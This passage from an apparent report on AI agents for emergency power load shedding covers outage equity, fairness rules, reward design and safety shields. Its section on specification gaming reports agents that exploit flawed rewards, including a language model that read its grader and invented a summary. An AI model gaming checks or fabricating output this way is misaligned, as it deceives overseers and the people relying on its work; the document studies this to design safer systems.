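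The two studies disagree about income. Lee and colleagues found that poorer areas suffered more, but in Shah's data the share of people without power was between 22% and 24% in every income group. After allowing for race and county, the odds of an outage rose by about 8% for each extra $10,000 of median income. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. More than 90% of Harris County's residents lost power at some point, so the inequality there was mostly in how long they went without it, which a satellite that passes once a night measures poorly. Phone activity may have exaggerated the income gap, since a family with a car or a generator can keep its phones charged.

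Surveys support the finding on race more clearly than the one on income. Grineski, Collins and colleagues interviewed 753 Texans by telephone in July 2021 for *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*. Black respondents, renters and people with children reported longer outages. The racial gap was smaller in another survey, which Shah cites, where 72% of Black and Latino respondents and 66% of white respondents had lost power.

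None of this shows that anyone chose feeders by race. Shah suggests other possible causes, including weaker local lines and differences between counties in how much load utilities had to shed. But deliberate outages do not seem to be fairer than accidental ones. In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) compared the Texas outages with those caused by Hurricane Ida in Louisiana later in 2021. By their measure, the managed outages in Texas were 3% to 19% more unequal. They used phone activity for Texas and a utility's outage map for Louisiana, so the lower end of that range could easily come from the difference in data.

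### How exemptions concentrate outages

Protecting critical loads makes outages longer for everyone else. If a utility rotates the cut evenly over the feeders it is willing to switch off, then

fraction of time without power = load to cut ÷ (total demand − protected demand − demand reserved for relays)

Suppose a utility with 1,000 MW of demand has to cut 200 MW. If it can rotate through every feeder, each customer is without power 20% of the time, or about five hours a day. If it protects 500 MW because of critical loads and reserves another 250 MW for under-frequency relays, only 250 MW remains to rotate, and those customers are without power 80% of the time, or more than 19 hours a day. If the cut grows to 300 MW, rotation becomes impossible. Many Texas utilities ended up in roughly this position.

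Homes on the same feeder as a hospital also keep their power, purely because of how the wires were laid out. Shah tested whether this explains the racial gap. Census areas containing a hospital, a police or fire station, or a water plant had about 16% lower odds of an outage, too small a difference to account for the gap. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, reports the same conclusion from the 2021 analysis. But the test is imprecise because a feeder can run through several census areas, so a hospital may protect homes in the next area and not those across the street. The true effect could therefore be larger.

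Before any emergency, an agent can list, for each critical site, how much ordinary demand is spared from outages because it shares the site's feeder. If a clinic uses 0.2 MW on a 10 MW feeder, keeping the feeder on to protect the clinic also spares 9.8 MW of other demand. The utility might do better to install a remote switch partway along the feeder or give the clinic a battery. For a gas facility that fuels a power plant, exempting the whole feeder is usually justified.

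### Five rules for sharing

Let xᵢ be the fraction of district i's energy demand that goes unsupplied during an emergency, Eᵢ the energy the district would have used, n the number of districts, and x̄ the average of the xᵢ. Most proposals use some version of these rules:

- Equal shares: xᵢ = xⱼ for every pair of districts.
- Smallest worst case: minimize the largest xᵢ.
- Leximin: minimize the largest xᵢ, then the second largest without making the largest worse, and so on.
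- Gini limit: keep G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄) below a set value.
- Vulnerability weights: minimize Σᵢ wᵢxᵢEᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is larger for districts whose residents would suffer more.

The Gini coefficient, G, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly districts share a power cut. It is 0 when every district loses the same fraction of its supply, and it approaches 1 when one district out of many bears the whole cut. With only three districts, its maximum is 0.67. For n districts, some power engineers divide by n(n − 1) instead of n², so that the maximum is always 1. An official who sets a limit of 0.5 needs to know which version the software uses.

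Leximin avoids a waste that strict equality can cause. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three households that need 2 kilowatts each and a station that can supply 4. Household 2 gets its power through household 1, so it can be on only when household 1 is. Leximin keeps household 1 on all the time and supplies each of the others half the time. Under equal shares, household 1 would also be off half the time, with no benefit to the others. The smallest-worst-case rule permits either plan, because the worst-off household has power half the time in both.

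Hartman and colleagues also proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Even checking whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard. For tree-shaped networks, they give a method that gets as close to the leximin optimum as the user wants in a manageable time. Utilities normally operate their distribution feeders as trees, so designers should still be able to use leximin.

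### Three districts, one shortage

Suppose a region is short of 100 MW for three hours. Districts A, B and C each use 100 MW, so one of them has to be off at any given time. Their values of lost load are $30,000, $10,000 and $5,000 per MWh. The last column of the table assumes that harm grows with the square of the outage's length.

| Plan | Hours off in A, B, C | Cost at constant value | Gini | Cost if harm grows with the square |
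|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only C | 0, 0, 3 | $1.5 million | 0.67 | $4.5 million |
| Split between B and C | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | $2.25 million | 0.33 | $3.4 million |
| Equal rotation | 1, 1, 1 | $4.5 million | 0 | $4.5 million |
| Least harm under the square | 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 | $2.7 million | 0.33 | $2.7 million |

At constant values, cutting only C costs 300 MWh × $5,000 = $1.5 million, and equal rotation costs three times as much. An agent without a fairness rule would cut C in this emergency and every later one like it.

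A vulnerability weight would not spread the outage either. If officials gave C a weight of 3 because its residents are poor, its weighted value would be $15,000 per MWh, and the agent would cut only B for all three hours. The Gini coefficient would still be 0.67. Weights change whose power is cut first, so a designer who wants people to take turns also needs another rule.

The last column sets the cost of an outage in each district at

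a × h²

where h is its length in hours and a is the cost of the first hour: $3 million in A, $1 million in B and $0.5 million in C. The total is lowest when one more minute without power would do equal harm in every district. That requires a × h to be the same everywhere, so outage lengths are inversely proportional to a. A is off for 18 minutes, B for 54 and C for 108. This plan spreads the outage over all three districts although its formula contains no fairness term. It also costs 40% less than either cutting only C or rotating equally.

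The square is an assumption, and for short outages it conflicts with the survey values, which fall as an outage goes on. A designer could instead use a curve that is nearly straight for the first few hours and then steepens. The agent would then concentrate short outages on a few customers and spread long ones among more of them.

The designer must also decide when the count of outage hours resets. If C's 108 minutes were split into two 54-minute outages and each was counted separately, its calculated harm would fall from $1.62 million to $0.81 million. An agent could exploit this by switching feeders on and off every few minutes to bring that figure close to zero. A cold house does not warm up in five minutes, so the count should fall gradually once supply returns.

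### What fairness cost in tests

When generation is short and every customer's supply has the same value, sharing the outages can add little to the total cost. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, removed the largest generator from a standard 14-node test grid, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. With a loose Gini limit, most of the cut fell on three nodes, and one of them lost nearly all its supply. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.05 spread the cut across the grid, while adding only 1.03 MW to the load shed and 1.27% to the cost. But the study priced all lost load at the same $500,000 per MWh. Sharing costs far more if values differ between districts as much as in the example above.

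Broken lines make fairness much more expensive. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, generated 9,765 cases of damage to a 14-node grid, each with five lines out of service. They measured

price of fairness = (load shed with the rule − least possible load shed) ÷ least possible load shed

and added a constraint whose strictness they could vary from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the highest price of fairness was 1.42, so the grid shed 142% more load than necessary. At 0.9 it was 4.02, or five times the necessary amount, and 1,715 of the cases had no solution at all. These are the worst cases, but they have a simple cause. If the damage isolates a district, no plan can restore it, and the only way to make the outcome more equal is to cut off other people too.

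Sundar and colleagues also tried priority weights alone. Doubling the weight on two loads lowered the average Gini coefficient from 0.86 to 0.85, which fits the example of districts B and C. Combining the weights with the fairness constraint worked better, because the cut was shared more widely and the high-priority loads bore a smaller part of it.

In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) simulated ten days of high wildfire risk, during which a utility had to switch off lines that could start fires. Without a fairness rule, customers lost 13.7% of their energy. When the software put a higher penalty on cutting places that had already lost supply, the outages were more even and the loss rose only to 14.7%. When it minimized the gap between the most and least affected places, customers lost 43.7%. Kody and colleagues think it closed the gap by cutting off places that could have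 kept their power, for no benefit. That run put a heavy weight on fairness, and lighter weights gave more reasonable results.

The Gini coefficient has the same flaw, because it is 0 when everyone has lost power. Any rule based on differences therefore needs a second rule that forbids the agent from disconnecting a customer unless doing so protects the grid or allows another customer to be reconnected. Operators can check this after an event by looking for feeders that were off when spare power could have supplied them.

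Zhou and colleagues limit how far any area's cut can exceed the average and how much any two areas' cuts can differ. They warn that removing all differences may be uneconomical or impossible. They also trained a neural network to predict which limits would bind, which reduced the solving time from about six seconds to 0.0003 seconds. That speed could matter when load must be shed faster than a person can react. For an order with a 30-minute deadline, six seconds is fast enough, and the full calculation is less prone to error.

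When a network is overloaded, location limits how outages can be shared more than any formula does. Suppose a line needs 100 MW of relief, and two districts with shift factors of 0.5 and 0.1 must each provide half of it. The utility must then cut 100 MW in the first district and 500 MW in the second. That total of 600 MW is three times the 200 MW it would have to cut if it used only the first district. In such cases, the agent should share outages among feeders that give similar relief, and make up for the remaining unfairness over time.

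### Remembering earlier outages

To even things out over time, the agent needs a record of who has already lost power. Kody and colleagues keep a running score for each place:

new score = 0.9 × old score + energy lost today

The penalty for cutting power to a place is proportional to its score. With a daily factor of 0.9, an outage counts for about half as much after a week and less than 5% as much after a month. This suits a ten-day fire emergency but not emergencies that come weeks or months apart. The Shreveport and New Orleans outages of 2025 were 29 days apart, so for a utility serving both cities, the first would have counted for almost nothing by the time of the second. A daily factor of 0.998 would halve the score in about a year.

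The score should probably include outages from storm damage, though some engineers may object that this mixes bad luck with decisions. The score's purpose is to limit what people suffer, and a family that has just spent two days without power because of a fallen tree is no better able to cope with a planned cut than one whose feeder the utility switched off.

### People who depend on electricity to stay alive

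Even a short outage can be dangerous for someone who uses an oxygen concentrator or a ventilator at home. Coleman and colleagues cite an official count of 246 deaths in Texas in 2021, and estimates closer to 700 that include people with chronic conditions or electrical medical devices.

Exempting every feeder that serves someone who depends on medical equipment would leave few feeders to rotate. Suppose one household in 500 depends on such equipment, and each feeder serves 1,500 households. If the dependent households are spread at random, the chance that a feeder serves none of them is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%, so about 95% of feeders would be exempt.

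Limiting how long each outage lasts works better than exempting whole feeders. If the equipment's batteries last four hours, the utility could restore the feeder within two, warn registered households beforehand and send help if a breaker fails to close. It could also supply larger batteries, which would cost less than an exemption and also help in storms. Someone whose equipment has no battery still needs an exemption or a place to go. The agent should show operators how many registered people each cut affects and how long their batteries will probably last.

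### When records are missing

A missing record can make a district look as if it has had no outages, and an agent that considers past outages would then cut its power first. The districts most at risk are those with old meters, tenants who have not registered a medical device, or a utility that reports late. When data are missing, the agent should use a cautious estimate, such as the average score of similar districts, and tell the operator it has done so.

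Outside researchers also need outage data to check whether the sharing is fair. Lee and colleagues asked the Houston utility for detailed records and did not get them. Satellite data is an imperfect substitute. When Shah's team compared its results with voltage sensors around Houston, the satellite method had missed about a quarter of the areas with outages, and it works worst in thinly populated places. Utilities could publish the hours lost on each feeder without identifying any household, which would settle most of the disagreement over income within weeks of an emergency.

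### Does willingness to pay undervalue poor households?

District C's low value of lost load may reflect low incomes. If so, an agent that uses stated values without adjustment would cut off poor people because they are poor.

Economists have a standard correction, which multiplies each value by

(average income ÷ district's income)^e

where e expresses how much more a dollar matters to someone with less money. Suppose incomes in A, B and C are $120,000, $60,000 and $30,000, and the reference is $60,000. With e = 1, the values become $15,000, $10,000 and $10,000. B and C are now equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer cutting C. With e = 0, nothing changes. No measurement of the grid can determine e, because it is a judgment about how much inequality matters.

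Defenders of unadjusted values reply that it is better to cut power where the loss is smallest and pay compensation. Compared with equal rotation, cutting only C saves A $3 million and B $1 million, and it costs C another $1 million. A and B could pay C $2 million and all three would be better off. This is a good argument if somebody makes the payment, as when customers accept lower rates in return for interruptions. Otherwise, C bears the loss without compensation. The payment would also come to only about $100 for each of C's roughly 20,000 homes, which would be little help to a person whose oxygen supply has stopped.

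Another reply is that some of the difference is unrelated to household wealth. District A might contain a cold store that supplies the whole city, and its losses would affect poor families too, so it would be wrong to ignore all differences in value. A workable compromise is to give all households the same basic value, raise it for medical need, extreme temperatures and long outages, and continue to use measured losses for businesses.

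### Should data centers go first?

A large data center can use as much power as a whole district, and it often has its own generators. Data centers are also making shortages more likely. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reported on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. The study covered PJM, which operates the largest US grid, serving all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. In the study's worst case, PJM would have to shed load on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows.

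A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect after that year to have equipment that lets the utility curtail them during load shedding. PJM followed with its own proposals in August 2026. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes new curtailment rules and an emergency purchase of generating capacity. New data centers of 50 MW or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. In November, grid operators filed plans with FERC for connecting large customers. Some of these plans focused on flexible demand and on customers that bring their own capacity, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

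There is a strong case for curtailing data centers first if they have backup power. Suppose the region in the example also has a 100 MW data center with diesel generators that cost $400 per MWh to run. Moving it to diesel for three hours costs $120,000, and nobody in A, B or C loses power. Yet if the agent counts the data center as a fourth district, the Gini coefficient is 0.75, worse than under any plan in the table. A fairness measure should therefore exclude customers who have agreed to be curtailed and can supply themselves.

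Data center owners can fairly object that some of their machines run services for hospitals or emergency calls. The new rules also treat two identical buildings differently if one connected a month earlier. The usual answer is that new customers know the terms before they build, whereas existing ones invested under other rules. People who live nearby can object to breathing exhaust from the diesel generators. A regulator could limit the hours of generator use at each site, and the agent would then have to track those hours like any other limited resource.

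Data centers can also leave the grid without being asked. On 22 July 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3,900 MW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, the largest such transfer in PJM's history, according to PJM (2026). An agent that planned to curtail them afterwards would have gained nothing, so an agent has to check how much power data centers are drawing before it counts on curtailing them. It should also curtail them in steps to avoid a jump in voltage and frequency. In November, PJM proposed rules to keep data centers connected through disturbances, and NERC made a separate proposal (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Such rules are compatible with curtailment because operators can plan for reductions they order.

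### Who should choose the rule

Engineers can calculate what each rule costs, but not whether it is worth $3 million to give three districts equal turns. People accountable to those affected should make that choice. In the United States, these are usually the state legislature and the utility regulator, which in New Orleans is the city council. The reliability coordinator decides how much load to shed and by when. The utility knows its feeders and can propose a rule, but it has commercial interests, such as keeping large customers, so it should not make the final decision.

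In *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks*, Aghajan, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues (2024) designed software that sheds the least critical loads first. They note that local authorities, utilities and system operators have to set the criticality values together, and that these values may change during an outage. If the values never changed, the software would cut the same loads every time. People with medical devices, tenants and small businesses should also have a say in the values, because their needs are the easiest to overlook.

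Elected officials may well try to protect their own voters, but leaving the decision to engineers or software would not make it neutral. Minimizing megawatts or dollars also favors some neighborhoods, and residents have no way to vote against a formula. A better safeguard is to publish the rule before the season in which it might apply, along with simulated hours of outage for each district, so that people can see any favoritism while there is still time to change the rule.

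Officials should choose the rule, even if the agent could argue persuasively for one. The agent should calculate the consequences of each option beforehand, report them to officials, and apply the rule they adopt. If it learned its rule from past outages, it could repeat the pattern found in Texas. If it could switch rules during an emergency, it could always find one that made its plan look fair, and residents would not know what to expect or what to appeal against.

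The adopted rule has to be precise enough for software to follow. It should state whether fairness is measured in hours, energy or the fraction of demand lost, how far back earlier outages count, who gets extra weight, and the longest outage allowed. It should also state which of these requirements the agent relaxes first, because in some emergencies it will not be able to meet them all. For example, officials might let the agent abandon equal turns first, then exceed the usual maximum outage length. They might let it disconnect feeders with medically dependent customers for longer than those customers' batteries last only when this is needed to prevent a wider collapse.

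## Turn the objective into a reward and hard limits

Once officials have ranked what to protect and adopted a rule for sharing outages, engineers have to turn these decisions into a reward for a learning agent or written instructions for a language-model agent. Both kinds of agent also need separate software to enforce limits, because an agent can do something dangerous while earning a high reward or after misreading an instruction.

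### How a reward trains an agent

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has published the reward formula for an agent that sheds load when voltage stays low. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and hold the voltage down for several seconds, even though the fault has cleared, according to *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Relays normally cut load in fixed steps in response. They do not coordinate between substations, so they may cut more than necessary. PNNL's agent instead chooses how much to cut at each location.

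Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, define the reward in two parts. If a monitored voltage is still below 95% of its nominal value more than four seconds after the fault clears, the reward for that step is −1000. Otherwise it is

r = c₁ × Σᵢ ΔVᵢ − c₂ × Σⱼ ΔPⱼ − c₃ × u

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔVᵢ | How far the voltage at location i is below the required level, as a negative fraction of nominal; zero if it is high enough |
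| ΔPⱼ | Load that the agent cuts at location j in this step, relative to a fixed reference power |
| u | Penalty for an invalid action, such as cutting load where none is left |
| c₁, c₂, c₃ | Weights that set the importance of each term |

The required level rises from 70% of nominal just after the fault to 80% after 0.33 seconds, 90% after 0.5 seconds and 95% after 1.5 seconds.

The agent is a neural network that reads the voltages and the load still connected, and outputs the cuts. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, in a loop:

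1. The training program starts with small random parameters.
2. It makes pairs of altered copies, adding a random change δ to the parameters in one copy and subtracting it in the other.
3. It runs each copy through simulated faults and averages the total reward, which gives R₊ for one copy and R₋ for the other.
4. It keeps the b changes that produced the highest rewards and moves the parameters toward the better copy of each pair.
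5. It repeats the loop with smaller and smaller changes.

The fourth step uses the formula

new parameters = old parameters + (α ÷ bσ) × Σ (R₊ − R₋) × δ

where α sets the size of the step and σ is the spread of the rewards. The reward enters only as the difference between two totals. Anything that raises the total therefore shapes the agent, whether or not the designer wanted it.

The weights determine how readily the agent cuts load, but the paper gives no values for them. Suppose c₁ is 100, c₂ is 50, and the voltage shortfalls add up to 0.08. The agent then loses 8 points of reward for each step at that voltage and 5 points once for a cut of 0.1, so the cut raises its total reward if it ends the shortfall even one step sooner. If c₂ were 100, the cut would have to save two steps. Halving the length of a step also makes the agent shed load more readily, even with the same weights, because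 it is penalized twice as often for the same shortfall but still only once for the cut.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions for agents that keep a simulated transmission grid within its limits. Lerousseau (2018), in *Design and implementation of an environment*, describes an early version of the simulator, built for the French transmission operator RTE and the research institute INRIA. RTE's records contained its dispatchers' actions but not their reasons, so researchers could not simply train an agent to imitate them. Instead, the agent learns from the simulator. At each step it receives the state of the grid and the reward for its last action, then chooses a change to the network. The simulator calculates the new flows and the next reward. Training aims to maximize

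G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The early simulator simplified the operator's job considerably. It treated the grid as safe if no line had reached its limit, without checking the N-1 criterion, because simulating every possible failure would have taken too much computing. Agents could switch lines or rearrange the connections inside a substation, but the simulator left out redispatch because of its cost.

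The 2020 competitions scored agents by adding up the cost of redispatch and of energy lost in the lines for as long as the grid stayed up. If the grid collapsed, the score also included a charge for all the demand in the remaining steps. This is a reasonable measure of how well an agent keeps a network running, but it doesn't account for which customers matter most.

### Where these rewards go wrong

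Some failures of such rewards have occurred in software or simulations, and others follow from the formulas but have not yet appeared in a grid agent.

| Flaw in the reward | Behavior it encourages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It uses measured demand, which falls when customers lose power | Cutting customers instead of finding more supply | Observed in Texas's pricing software in 2021; reasoned for a learning agent |
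| The episode ends before restoration | Cutting load and leaving it off | Reasoned; Duke's tool left customers off because of a software fault, not a reward |
| It pays for every step that the grid survives | Running overloaded lines, or keeping the same district off | Survival with overloaded lines observed in simulation; the effect on districts reasoned |
| The charge of −1000 replaces all the other terms | Cutting any amount of load at no extra cost once recovery is late | Reasoned from PNNL's formula |
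| Only low voltage costs anything | Cutting so much load that the voltage rises too far | Reasoned; load shedding did raise voltage in Spain in 2025 |

A reward that penalizes the measured shortage can repeat the mistake in Texas's pricing software, because

fall in measured shortage = supply added + demand disconnected

Disconnecting 100 MW of customers therefore reduces the penalty as much as adding 100 MW of supply, and it avoids the cost of running a power plant.

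*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a toy version of this problem. A simulated robot earned reward when a sensor detected less dirt, and it could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 of a possible 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for holding undelivered dirt at the end, along with demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it ended the run holding a third, which also raised its sensor score. For a dispatch agent, the equivalent is a penalty for the estimated demand on every disconnected feeder.

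PNNL's reward penalizes a load cut only at the moment the agent makes it. A 100 MW cut therefore receives the same penalty whether customers wait ten minutes and lose 17 MWh or ten hours and lose 1,000 MWh. This is acceptable for an agent that acts for a few seconds and then hands over to another system, but not for one that manages the whole outage.

Longer episodes would help only if the discount factor were high enough. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.95, a loss three hours away counts for 16% of its value, and one twelve hours away for less than 0.1%. The agent would almost ignore a gas plant that runs out of fuel that evening. A designer can use a γ very close to 1 and add a charge when the episode ends:

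final charge = V × Σⱼ (load still off at j × expected hours until restoration)

where V is the value of lost load. The expected hours have to come from outside the agent, because an agent that supplied its own estimate could reduce the charge by being optimistic.

A survival bonus becomes dangerous when the designer gives the agent new actions. In a game about switching lines, surviving longer mostly means running the grid better. If the designer also lets the agent shed feeders but keeps the same bonus, an agent that leaves one district dark for the whole emergency earns as much as one that rotates the outage. Designers therefore need to review the reward again whenever they change the agent's list of actions.

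### Agents that game their specifications

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this by training agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in a video game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control. Five of the rewards led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those cases the behavior changed suddenly once the agent became capable enough.

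In one traffic simulation, the reward was the cars' average speed, used as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller neural networks learned to let cars merge smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars, which kept the highway fast but left people stuck on the ramp. A dispatch agent that kept the main grid stable by leaving one neighborhood without power would be making a similar choice.

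Pan and colleagues divide reward flaws into three types, all of which can occur in dispatch. A reward can have the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for cutting load. It can measure the wrong thing, such as metered demand instead of what customers need. Or it can cover too little, such as only the first hour of a two-day outage. In most of their cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so a close match between the two on ordinary days is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

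Language models game specifications too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task that had an unintended way to score well. Every frontier model tested used the unintended way at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

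In one reported case, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. The model read the grading program, found that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. A dispatch agent with a missing feeder reading could similarly invent one if its validator accepted any number in the expected range.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. All three are now old models, so the ranking may not hold for their successors. Rates were among the highest in a sales task, where a model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. These rates can't be used as estimates for grid dispatch, where opportunities for gaming may be rarer or harder to recognize. But the choice of model clearly matters, so a utility should repeat its own tests for gaming whenever its vendor replaces the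 model.

### Multipliers and barriers

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the safety requirement separate from the reward. Vu and colleagues define a safety function f that is positive when voltages are within bounds, and train the agent to maximize the expected value of

r + λ × f

The multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty for violations. After each training round, the program doubles λ if any simulated fault led to a violation and halves it otherwise.

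The constrained agent did better than the agent trained on the plain reward in the cases the paper presents. After a fault at one location, the plain-reward agent let the voltage recover too slowly at three of the four monitored places, while the constrained agent met the requirement at all four. The constrained agent also did better after a fault at a location absent from its training. Both tests used a simulated grid with 39 nodes, and training covered only nine scenarios, one for each combination of three locations and three fault durations. One of the durations was zero, so three of the nine scenarios had no fault.

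A multiplier gives no guarantee for an individual emergency. In its formal version, the constraint applies to an average. If nine faults have a safety margin of 0.05 and a tenth has −0.3, the average is 0.015, which counts as safe. The doubling rule is stricter because it responds to any violation, but λ falls after every round without one, which pushes the agent back toward the boundary. The multiplier stops changing when training ends, so it cannot respond to a new kind of fault after that.

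The constraint can also define "safe" incorrectly. In this design, voltages up to 150% of nominal count as safe, although MISO treats anything above 105% as a possible emergency. Even if the training method works as intended, an agent could satisfy the constraint in training and still cause an overvoltage like the one in Spain.

In a second design, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, subtract a barrier from the reward:

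B = Σᵢ 1 ÷ (Vᵢ − required level)²

where Vᵢ is the voltage at location i. The penalty grows without limit as a voltage approaches the required level. The paper argues that a trained agent will therefore almost surely never cross the boundary, because doing so would make its reward infinitely bad.

That argument has a gap, because a simulator calculates the voltage only at separate moments, and the voltage can cross the boundary between them. If the required level is 0.95, the barrier penalty is 10,000 at a voltage of 0.96 or 0.94, but only 100 at 0.85. A fall from 0.96 to 0.85 between two steps therefore reduces the penalty by 99%. The ordinary reward still penalizes low voltage, so the agent would not necessarily prefer this, but the barrier would encourage it. The barrier penalty should keep rising as the voltage falls further below the required level.

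Control engineers use a different tool with a similar name. A control barrier function limits how fast an agent may use up its safety margin:

next margin ≥ (1 − a) × current margin

where a is between 0 and 1. Suppose the most heavily loaded line is at 90% of its limit, so the margin is 10%, and a is 0.2. The margin may then shrink to 8% in the next step but no further. Software checks each proposed action against this rule and rejects it, or finds the nearest action that complies.

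The rule can also guide recovery when an emergency begins outside the limit, as often happens. A line at 110% of its limit has a margin of −10%, and the rule requires at least −8% after the next step. After six five-minute steps, the line may still be at 102.6%, so it could miss a 30-minute deadline for returning to the limit. If the designer measures the margin from 95% instead of 100%, the rule requires the line to be at 98.9% or less by the deadline. This assumes that the grid model is right and that some available action satisfies the rule.

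### What a safety shield did in tests

A safety shield checks each action the agent chooses before it takes effect. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op, a simulator used for L2RPN. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocked the action and the agent did nothing in that step.

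Malik trained the agents on a 14-node grid with a reward that penalized overloads and collapse and encouraged longer operation. The hardest test forced a line out of service in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps. In a hierarchical version of the agent, the learned part chose from a list of broad changes to the network, and a lower layer checked them and carried them out.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average blocked actions |
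|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but the average peak was still well above the limit, so a designer should not treat survival as proof of safety. When the grid is already overloaded, blocking a bad action and doing nothing instead can leave it overloaded. An operator should also know how many actions the shield blocks, because an agent that is stopped 23 times has probably learned a poor strategy, and the shield could miss a bad action later.

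Results were less impressive on a larger, 118-node grid. Without retraining, the plain agent survived all 200 steps with an average peak loading of 88%. Adding the safety filter alone raised that average to 91%, while the hierarchical version with the filter averaged 87%. Without a severe disturbance, the protection added little. The protection might well matter more in an emergency, but Malik did not report a forced-outage test on that grid.

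The evidence for dispatch is narrower than the paper's conclusions. According to its appendix, the agents can only do nothing or disconnect one line, although the main text also lists redispatch and reconnection. Lerousseau notes that RTE's dispatchers seldom disconnect lines except for maintenance, because this usually reduces the grid's capacity. Malik's text also still contains a note to insert the charts, which suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully. The experiments are still a useful demonstration of the method, but they do not show how a shield would handle load shedding.

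A shield that looks only one step ahead also misses mistakes that cause harm later. Discharging a battery for the next five minutes can be safe during those minutes but leave nothing for the evening peak. A shield for emergency dispatch has to simulate far enough ahead to include battery levels, the next handover in a rotation and the reconnection of feeders. Longer simulations take more time and depend more on forecasts, so the shield may need a fast check for every action and a slower one for the whole plan.

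### When part of the objective is in words

A language-model agent receives much of its objective as text. The prompt might include instructions to act as an expert operator, protect hospitals, and cut load only as a last resort. Officials can read these instructions more easily than a set of reward weights, but the model may interpret "last resort" differently in two similar emergencies. The model also has tendencies from training that the prompt does not describe.

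Asking a model for one answer and carrying it out works badly. *GridDebugAgent*, a system described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), repairs simulated grids through repeated attempts and checks. Its developers compared this with asking GPT-4o, an older model, for a single repair. The single repair cleared every violation in 0% to 23.1% of cases, depending on which of three sets the cases came from. In the hardest set, it reduced the total number of violations only from 321 to 317. Newer models would probably do better, but their repairs would still need to be checked by calculation.

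More recent designs therefore separate proposing actions from checking them. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), the prompt lists the available actions and tells the model to prefer reconfiguring the network, then using batteries, then cutting load. The model returns commands in a fixed format, and software tries them on a copy of the grid. A power-flow calculation works out the resulting voltages and line loadings to check whether the violations are gone. A validating agent then approves the changes, or undoes them and requests another plan. The paper reports better results than its comparison methods on standard test grids, but describes the system as exploratory rather than ready for use.

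Grid-Agent also tries to use as few actions as possible. This is sensible for switching, where each operation can go wrong, but it could favor one large power cut in a single district over three smaller cuts in different places. The preference for fewer actions can therefore unintentionally determine how outages are shared.

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) gives the model less freedom. Ordinary software lists every valid action (serving a load, repairing a line, closing a switch or starting a local generator), then shortens the list. A set of GPT-5.4 agents writes four to six plans from the remaining actions. The software simulates each plan on a copy of the grid and rejects any step that puts a voltage outside 95% to 105% of nominal or a line above its limit. Another agent chooses a plan, and the system carries out only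 the first action before planning again. If a model returns an unusable answer, the software chooses using a fixed scoring formula instead.

In 25 test scenarios on each of three grids, this system restored more priority-weighted load than two trained agents and a conventional search program. Its margin over the search program was often small. On the largest grid, the margin was 31% with ten actions allowed but under 4% with fifteen. The system took 26 minutes per scenario on average, and 48 minutes for fifteen actions on the largest grid. Restoration can often wait that long, but an order to shed load within 30 minutes leaves little time to run the system.

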